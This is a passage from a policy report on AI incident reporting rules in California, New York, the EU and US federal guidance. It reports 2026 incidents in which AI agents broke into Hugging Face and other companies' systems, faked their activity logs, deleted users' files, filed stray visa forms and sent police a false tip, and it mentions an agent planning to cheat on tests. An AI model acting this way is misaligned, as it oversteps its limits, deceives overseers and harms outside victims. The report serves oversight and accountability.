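The most direct damage to customers came from a released product. In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and, in some cases, whole databases without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels this an AI incident because the model caused real harm. The entry is from a monitor that uses AI to classify news reports. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand.

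### Tests that reached live systems

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission's AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks on Hugging Face and these three companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the two developers monitor the use of their models.

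In a different test, an Anthropic model filed applications for non-immigrant visas through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials hadn't processed any of them, and the model didn't compromise the department's systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and the next day published a report that didn't name the systems involved, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). At least five weeks therefore passed between the last application and the day Anthropic told the department.

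An Anthropic model also posed as someone with information about an unsolved homicide and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Both the police and Anthropic confirmed this, according to *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026). The visa forms and the tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they affected public authorities directly.

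On 9 October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force responded to the incidents by saying that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models as a national security obligation. The statement named no penalties, and its legal basis is unclear. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026) had found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models.

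Agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI during a test by Trajectory Labs. The state laws require only the model's developer to report, so a separate company that runs a test does not have to. The developer may never learn of the event unless the tester tells it.

### The verdicts

The table applies the definitions from the previous section to each incident. Officials have issued only one of these verdicts, California's verdict on the Hugging Face incident. The others are interpretations of the legal texts and what is publicly known. New York shares a column with California because it adopted the same four kinds of incident, although its law does not take effect until January 2027. In the federal column, "reportable" means only that the event meets the definition of a control incident, because the guidance creates no duty to report.

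| Incident | California and New York | EU AI Act | Federal guidance | Deciding clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | California officials: not reportable. Interpretation: arguable | Arguable; OpenAI reported it | Reportable | States: deception of the developer. EU: the exemption for testing, and whether one of the four listed harms followed |
| German wiki | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable | States and EU: no listed harm. Federal: significant actions without instruction |
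| RubyGems | Not reportable | Arguable if the researchers are right | Arguable | EU: how serious an attempted attack has to be. Federal: whether the agents tried to exploit a flaw |
| Post to GitHub | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable | States and EU: no listed harm. Federal: breach of the operator's limits |
| Deleted files and databases | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable | States: no injury, and far below $1 billion. EU: serious harm to property. Federal: whether the user's instructions covered the deletion |
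| Claude in three companies' systems | Not reportable | Arguable; Anthropic told the Commission | Reportable | States: no injury. EU: the same two questions as for Hugging Face |
| Visa applications | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Federal: whether 20 unprocessed forms are "significant" |
| False tip to police | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable | States: the model deceived the police, not its developer |
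| Epoch AI's website | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Federal: whether the probing was a control incident, a near-miss or neither |

The federal definition gives the most consistent answers because it depends on what an agent did. An agent in a hacking test has instructions to break into something, but nobody told these agents to attack real companies.

### Was California right about Hugging Face?

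At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died or was injured, so the attack didn't qualify as a loss of control or a theft of weights, and it fell far short of a catastrophe.

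The clause on deception is harder to apply. Its exclusion for safety evaluations doesn't cover a hacking test like OpenAI's, as the previous section explained, although KQED writes that it expressly does. An April test of Anthropic's Mythos model is closer to what the exclusion describes. A researcher challenged an early version to escape from an isolated system and send a message, and it did. But the model went further than the researcher had asked, so the exclusion may not cover everything it did.

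METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. If this misled OpenAI's monitoring, the first half of the deception clause might apply. METR published its findings on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may have judged the case on less evidence than is now public.

The second half requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents without sufficient safeguards could now take dangerous actions that no human directed, which supports filing a report. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and nothing they did came close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but a cautious developer should have filed a report once it knew about the logs.

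New York's law would probably lead to the same result next year. The broader definition that the legislature passed in 2025 could have changed that result, since an attack that 700 agents carried out without anyone ordering it is fairly good evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The seventeen thousand wiki posts are much weaker evidence, although the agents in both cases communicated in ways that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

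The state can still act without an incident report, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. But an investigation that starts after a company publicly discloses an incident can't replace a reporting duty, because it misses incidents that companies don't disclose. The state can also learn very little from an absence of reports if almost nothing is reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

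### What the EU report does and doesn't settle

OpenAI's decision to report the attack doesn't prove that the AI Act required it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that reporting was required, while Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable. The Commission has asked for more information but hasn't published a conclusion.

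The first dispute concerns an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test.

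Küsters's reading would, oddly, require a developer that openly tested an agent on real websites to follow the Act, but not one whose agent reached real websites by escaping. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but Sol's involvement gives the Commission a way to apply the Act even if it accepts Küsters's exemption for that model.

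The Act would also have to cover the harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents obtained limited private data. If this included personal data, the clause on fundamental rights could apply. Otherwise, the Commission would have to argue that taking over a company's servers is serious harm to property. A future attack by an unreleased model that copied only test answers would lack both connections to the Act, so OpenAI's report may be a weak precedent.

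The German wiki is a simpler case. The episode was a nuisance to the site's owner, but flooding a dormant site with posts doesn't obviously lead to any of the four listed harms. The Next Web notes that it doesn't fit neatly into security breaches or serious harm, the two categories for which the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines. But according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code also requires companies to look for incidents in outside sources, including research papers and media reports. OpenAI therefore still has to decide whether an episode was serious, even if outsiders found it first.

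### Where the rules draw the line

The state laws treat the attack on Hugging Face the same way as 20 visa forms that nobody processed. The attack involved hundreds of agents and a company that lost control of a server, while the forms could have wasted a few hours of officials' time. The laws' reporting triggers depend on whether the damage took a particular form, not on how dangerous the agent's behaviour was.

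The kind of harm an incident causes depends partly on luck. The same agents, helped by the same mistakes at OpenAI, could have entered a hospital's network and injured someone, and California might then have required a report.

Under the laws, it also matters little whether the agent reached someone else's property. Until 8 July, most of what OpenAI's staff had noticed was on the company's own systems, and a company can reasonably investigate that itself. But the accounts hijacked in May, the three companies' systems and the wiki all belonged to others. Their owners hadn't agreed to take part in a test and couldn't check the developer's version of what had happened.

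Older data breach and securities laws apply to some agent incidents. Merken and Scarcella explain that every US state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These rules are poorly suited to agents. If an agent breaks into a company, that company may have to notify its users, but the agent's developer may not have to report anything, even though it has the logs needed to explain the attack.

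So far, the public has learned about these incidents in other ways. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near-misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. That would fix the main gap, because most of the incidents in the table happened in tests, but it wouldn't help with events the developer hasn't noticed.

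California already has one possible route to a broader definition. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules. A developer that chooses the federal alternative and then doesn't follow it breaks state law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If the office designated a federal standard based on control incidents, a developer that opted in would have to report an attack like the one in July, but few developers would volunteer for the stricter rule.

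### The case for leaving harmless breaches unreported

The visa applications are a good argument for a narrow reporting duty. Only the State Department needed to know about them, since it could find and discard the forms. A second report to California's emergency office would have achieved nothing. A developer can deal with many stray actions like this by telling the person affected and fixing the fault.

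A mandatory report also has drawbacks that a private notice doesn't. Anthropic's disclosure prompted a national directive within about a day, which gives other companies a reason to search less thoroughly for stray forms of their own. The task force seems to have recognised this problem. In November, it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

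Developers can also share lessons without a formal filing. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a qualifying event, from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. An incident in which an agent posts to GitHub during a test may be more useful to engineers at other developers than to a regulator.

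The events before the Hugging Face attack are the best evidence against a narrow reporting duty. Under a broader one, a regulator would have received a report in late May that an agent was leaving notes on an internal service and sometimes reaching the internet. The regulator might well have done nothing. But to write the report, the team that saw the activity would have had to explain it to someone senior, and OpenAI's leaders might then have known about the message board when the service failed on 5 July. A reporting duty can therefore help even if the regulator never reads the report, because it makes employees share information within the company.

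Developers can provide this benefit without making a separate public filing for every harmless event. A developer could keep an internal register of breaches on its own systems, have a senior person review it each week, and send the regulator only a count and any event still unexplained after, say, 14 days. If the team had entered what it saw on 29 May, the developer would have sent the item to the regulator on 12 June, four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A developer should have to report breaches of other people's systems at once, even when the damage is small, because it can't know how much harm it has done until it talks to the owner.

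The draft trigger at the end of the previous section mostly follows this line. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the hijacked accounts and the three companies that Claude models entered. It is stricter than the register proposed here because it would also cover the message board inside OpenAI, where the agents evaded a safeguard. It wouldn't cover the visa forms or the false tip, because anyone may use a public form. That seems right for the forms but too lenient for the tip, which could have sent detectives after an innocent person. A better draft would also cover false statements to public authorities, unless the developer withdraws the statement before anyone acts on it.

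## How to file a report, investigate and restart

A developer that discovers a serious incident has to stop the agent, save the evidence, warn whoever the agent harmed and tell the right authorities, often within the same few days. California allows 15 days for the official report. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

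### When the clock starts

A deadline that ran from the event would often expire before the developer knew about it. If the deadline runs from a formal decision, the developer can postpone it by taking longer to decide. The four-day disclosure rule for American public companies has this weakness, although companies must not delay the decision unreasonably. The AI rules start the deadline when the developer finds out, but they differ on what it has to find out.

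| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | Discovers the critical safety incident |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers that a critical safety incident poses this risk |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
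| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

California's 24-hour notice goes to the police or another public safety authority suited to the danger. The statute, as printed by Counsel Stack, makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour one. This leaves unclear whether the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report, so a careful developer would send both.

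Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent doing routine work for its developer's staff breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and makes the booking system fail. The agent runs on a frontier model that the developer already sells in New York and Europe. Nobody at the company notices the break-in until 3 May, when an engineer reads old logs. At 2 pm on 10 May, the hospital confirms that the failure caused a serious injury to a patient. On 17 May, the company's lawyers conclude that this was a loss of control that caused an injury, and therefore a critical safety incident.

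| Due | Report | Counted from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | EU, serious cybersecurity breach | 3 May, when the engineer found the break-in |
| 13 May, 2 pm | New York | 10 May, when the hospital confirmed the injury |
| 25 May | EU, serious harm to health | 10 May |
| 25 May or 1 June | California | 10 May, or 17 May if "discovering" an incident requires a legal conclusion |
| 5 June | EU, first progress update | 8 May, the date of the first EU report |

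The first row assumes that a breach is reportable even without one of the harms listed in the AI Act, an assumption that lawyers dispute. The later Californian date would be hard to defend because the statute refers to discovering an incident, not classifying it. If the hospital had also said on 10 May that the agent could still shut down equipment patients depended on, California's urgent notice would have been due by 2 pm the next day.

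The company took two months to notice the break-in and still met every reporting deadline. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. Regulators could at least measure the problem by asking for the date of the event and the date when anyone at the company first saw a sign of it. The second date matters because what some employees know may not reach others who need to act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the July outage. The safest rule would be to count the deadline from when any employee or contractor has good grounds to suspect an incident.

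### What the report should contain

California's form needs to cover only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer in the example could provide this in three sentences. If it later learns why the agent broke in, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. The EU Code requires much more. The first report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer must also analyse the root cause.

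*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's behaviour into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent, contextual factors from the task and the setting, and cognitive errors from how the agent interpreted information or chose what to do. A prompt injection may involve all three: the software didn't screen incoming text, a page was malicious, and the agent mistook the page's text for its user's instructions. The developer can fix the screening, and the customer can block the site.

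Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about attacks on agents for *Beyond Predictable Paths*, and added memory, delegation and communication between agents to this list.

| Record | What an investigator could learn |
| --- | --- |
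| Prompts, chain of thought, actions and results | Whether anyone told the agent to do it, and when its plan changed |
| Tools, their versions and the agent's permissions | Whether the agent had access it didn't need |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), scaffolding and training changes | Whether the developer's other products have the same fault |
| Everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory | Whether an earlier task, or an attacker, planted the idea |
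| Messages and delegated tasks between agents | Which agent started it, and whose authority the others relied on |
| Network, connected systems and monitors | Which barrier failed |

An agent's chain of thought can help investigators, but it can also mislead them. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping software tests. The same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour. A report should therefore state whether the developer trained the model on its chain of thought, because if so, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence.

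Both papers cover what investigators would probably need, but neither tests which records solved real cases, so a regulator should expect to revise the list. It also shouldn't ask for all of this in the first report. The experts warned that reports could leak private data and that attackers could target the reporting system because it would hold a collection of agents' weaknesses. Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into a report from what the developer keeps and gives to investigators on request. That seems better, provided the developer still has the evidence when investigators ask for it.

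### How long to keep the logs

The EU requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify fields for tool use, memory or delegation, and that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. An attacker might plant a false supplier's bank details in an office agent's memory in January, and the agent might not pay that supplier until August. By then, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the record of who planted the details.

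Privacy is a much better reason to delete logs than the cost of storage. If an agent does 2 million tasks a day and each leaves a 1-megabyte log, a year's logs take up 730 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $15,000 a month, which is very little for a company running an agent on that scale. A sensible compromise between privacy and the needs of investigators would be to keep the text of people's documents and messages for six months, and a bare record of the agent's actions, accounts and memory changes for two years. A developer that suspects an incident should stop deleting anything related to it.

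Investigators also have to be able to combine the logs into one timeline. Agents often run on many machines at once, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that those machines' clocks may differ. If one clock is 40 seconds fast, an investigator could conclude that an agent acted before it received the message that prompted the action.

### Who can read a report

In California, developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This is a weakness, because outsiders discovered several of the 2026 incidents first.

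The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Nobody has to warn other developers whose agents might have the same fault. Journalists can't get the reports through a public-records request.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. This would work well with 200 incidents a year, but if there were only two, even a brief description could identify the company, so the office might publish little more than the number of incidents. The first report could be very short, since officials decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold.

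### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

The federal guidance from October 2026 divides the work after detection into three stages, which *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises as respond, recover and report. In the first stage, the developer should collect, retain and analyse evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. In the second, it should verify and strengthen containment before resuming. In the third, it should deal with affected parties, the government and the public. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's current term for advanced AI.

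The guidance lists preserving evidence before shutting the agent down. The order matters because NIST, NSA and CISA also advise running agents on single-use machines, which typically lose their contents when they stop. Switching one off before copying its data may erase the agent's working files and the only copy of its latest messages. But engineers can't leave an agent running while they copy a disk if it is attacking a hospital.

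The developer can usually stop most of the harm and keep the machine intact by cutting the agent's network connection first. Staff can then copy the machine's memory and files, cancel every password and access key the agent could have seen, and shut the machine down. They should store the copies where no agent can change them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs. Staff may need to repeat these steps for other agents on the network, because stopping one agent out of 700 achieves little.

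Companies need to decide most of this beforehand. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance encourages them to write shutdown policies for when to take a model or test offline. It also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the model. Following that advice would require a real change from leading developers, which rely almost entirely on AI for this work, as METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October. They do so because there is too much data for people to read.

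### Proving that it is safe to restart

Repairing a service isn't enough if agents can still misuse it. At OpenAI, engineers restored an internal service without removing the agents' ability to use it for unauthorised messages, and a second message board followed.

Before restarting, a developer should be able to explain how the agent got out, close that route, and search for anything the agent left behind, such as notes to other agents or copied passwords. It should then try to reproduce the failure behind a second barrier. Suppose agents escaped in one of every 200 runs, and the developer wants to show that its repair made escapes at least ten times rarer. By the rule of three, it needs 6,000 independent runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000. Twenty clean runs would be almost no evidence that the repair worked, because even without it there would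 be a 90% chance of no escapes.

Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after being told the risks. This would help most if the briefing were in writing and included the number of test runs, any unexplained activity and any objections from the staff who investigated. An executive who restarted a test despite those objections would then be doing so knowingly.

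### Telling the victims

California's reporting section doesn't require the developer to notify a person or company harmed by its agent. The federal practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

Victims usually need different information than regulators do, and they need it sooner. The hospital in the example would want to know which accounts the agent used, when it had access, what it copied or changed, and whether it could get back in. The developer's logs may be the only complete record of this. A legal duty to send the victim these facts within 24 hours of identifying it would take little work to meet and would probably prevent more harm than a faster report to the state. The developer could correct mistakes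 later.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The White House task force demanded that developers tell victims. In its statement of 9 October, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the task force told Anthropic to be immediately transparent with the public and "the entities involved", and to help those it had affected. It also demanded immediate disclosure from all other companies.

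The statement doesn't define an incident, give a deadline in hours or name an office to receive reports, so a developer can't tell from it whether to notify the White House when an agent submits a single web form by mistake. The statement does mention a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers, which Emergent describes as nonbinding.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In mid-November, the Pentagon official Emil Michael was still working with companies on standard protocols for reporting incidents, according to Emergent.

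At its meeting on 12 November, the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks against them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. These reports could reveal agent activity that developers had missed or kept quiet about. But the 2015 law that underpins the sharing of cyber-threat information, and protects companies that share it, expires in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Unless Congress renews it, companies will lose that protection just as the task force is asking them to share more.

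### Who should investigate

GovAI says voluntary investigations of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, didn't cover what OpenAI's staff knew in May. The EU doesn't require an outside investigation even after a developer reports a serious incident.

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. To make these possible, it wants rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it couldn't tell whose agent was responsible. After an investigation, developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they had made them, and other companies would learn from what happened.

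Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily for investigations on a few little-known nonprofits, including METR and Redwood, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms are better at tracing a break-in through a network, but METR knows more about why a model might attempt one, so a serious case probably needs both. Whether the investigators can choose which dates, staff and records to examine matters more than which organization they come from.

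There may also be far too many incidents to investigate. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of test escapes may have happened over the summer. A regulator could require an outside investigation whenever an agent enters someone else's system or goes unnoticed for more than two weeks, and check a random sample of the other incidents. If a developer had 1,000 of these other incidents and had wrongly labelled 10% of them as minor, a sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one mislabelled incident.

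### Should the law protect companies that report?

Reporting an incident can cost a company more than hiding it. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost contracts and legal claims if it became known, and there is a 20% chance that it would become known without a report. If the developer hides the incident and is found out, it also pays California's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected cost of hiding the incident is 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million, compared with $5 million for reporting it. A company caught hiding an incident would probably lose more customers too, but the $3.8 million gap is large.

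With no other changes, the fine would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to cost a company less than not reporting. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is well above that. The law could instead reduce the cost of reporting with a safe harbour, a promise of limited legal consequences for those who come forward. Aviation has long protected some reports this way. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for AI, and according to Emergent, the White House task force's November advice to federal agencies would create one for 12 months. The advice can't stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing.

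The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect negligent companies. Suppose engineers warn in January that a monitor doesn't cover the company's internal agents. Managers ignore them, and in March an agent escapes through that gap. If a prompt report freed the company from all penalties, it would go unpunished for ignoring the engineers. Emergent's account of the task force's advice mentions no exception for a case like this.

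The law can avoid this problem by protecting the report while still allowing punishment for the earlier conduct. A regulator couldn't use the March report as evidence, but it could use the engineers' January emails. For an honest mistake, it could also waive the fine if the developer reported on time, preserved the logs, told the victims and fixed the fault. It shouldn't waive the fine if the same fault causes a second incident, because the developer has already been warned. Victims should keep their right to compensation in every case, since they had no say in whether the developer deserved leniency.

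Even with this narrower protection, reporting would still cost most of the $5 million, because customers could leave and victims could sue. Fines for concealment would therefore also have to rise. In the example, if protection cut the cost of reporting to $3 million, a fine above $10 million would make reporting cheaper than concealment.

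## Whether the duties have changed what AI developers do

The new laws have led developers to publish more. There is much less evidence that they have made developers test more, or delay or change a release.

A duty has an effect only if developers behave differently than they would have without it. Suppose a company published a safety report with every model in 2025 and still does so in 2026, when a law requires it. The law changed nothing if the company would have continued anyway, but it made a difference if the company was about to stop because a rival had stopped. An observer would see the same reports in either case. It therefore helps to compare developers that the law covers with developers it doesn't, and to look for changes that are hard to explain without the law.

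### What developers did before the laws

Most leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that have published one since the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. California's legislators described frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" in findings quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but added that not all developers reported consistently enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), some system cards already met some of the requirements of California's SB 53.

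Incident reporting was much weaker. Just before the law took effect, CalMatters reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford University study regularly published incident reports, and that the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish reports on criminals and propagandists who misused their models, but those reports did not concern agents that act on their own.

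So the laws had the most room to change incident reporting, and to change the developers that had published the least.

### The new documents

The clearest effect of the duties is additional paperwork. Anthropic announced its California framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on 19 December, 13 days before the law took effect. Zhu found that the framework's revision rules follow the statute almost word for word. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Both companies already had voluntary safety policies and kept them, so they probably would not have written these extra documents without the laws.

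A second Californian law, AB 2013, shows how much such documents can vary. It requires companies to describe their training data and took effect on the same day as SB 53. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. OpenAI posted a short document with sentences such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services. All three companies had the same duty and deadline, so the differences came from how much each was willing to disclose.

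### How the frameworks changed

SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the frameworks' binding text.

Zhu then compared the changes with the developers' public accounts of them. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or announcement. For 64% of the changes in those eight, the developer's account didn't show which commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of these cases, the developer mentioned the general topic but not the specific change. For example, Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research and replaced a comparison with 2020–2024 by one with "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said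 it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

SB 53 took effect about halfway through the sample. The first three rows below add up Zhu's counts for individual revisions.

| | Six revisions before 1 January 2026 | Six revisions since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
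| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes the developer's account didn't identify (three revisions before, five since) | 60% | 67% |

Developers added more than twice as many commitments after the law took effect. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the 121 added commitments, and the count for the Korean company Naver is too high because its earlier framework survives only as a summary. The laws are still a plausible reason for the increase, because they list topics that a framework has to cover. But developers weakened about as many commitments as before and explained their changes no better. The rise from 60% to 67% is small enough to be chance.

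This doesn't mean that developers broke the law, because SB 53 requires them to justify a material change, not to list what changed. But xAI's June 2026 revision of its framework deserves a regulator's attention. The published revision made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Zhu found no account of it. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the changes add up to a "material modification", the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a violation, but a regulator could investigate without access to xAI's models.

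The study has some weaknesses. Claude models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed about how clearly a developer had announced a change, though the overall rates moved by only a few points. The sample also leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu wants the law to require developers to list each material change and its direction. That would take very little work, and Anthropic already does most of it by publishing marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of version 3.0, its largest.

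### Grades before and after

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures conduct more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3. Seven of the companies also appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out two months before California's governor signed SB 53.

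| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The average for the five American companies rose by 0.03, while the average for the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, rose by 0.18. Without xAI, the American average also rose by 0.18. If the American laws had raised standards much, the American companies should have improved more than the Chinese ones, over which California has little practical power.

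This test is crude because two companies make a poor control group, China has its own rules on reporting unlawful AI content, and the indicators changed between the two editions. The letter grades are also less clear if the comparison starts in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have fallen since then, and Meta's has risen. The index could detect a large effect of the law, but probably not a modest one.

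The grades by subject are more informative. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. On existential safety, which includes planning for the loss of control over AI, no company scored above a D+. The reviewers found that the five American companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. This is roughly what one would expect from laws that require disclosure but let the developer decide the content.

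The French company Mistral came last, with 0.33 and an F for risk assessment, even though it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions whose law directly requires tests, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce that law when the reviewers collected their evidence. The grade may also be somewhat unfair, because signatories send the Code's main documents to the AI Office, and reviewers who rely mostly on public evidence wouldn't see them.

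### Accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 on two occasions.

In February, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require those safeguards at that level. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found that this one couldn't. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't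 look ambiguous to him.

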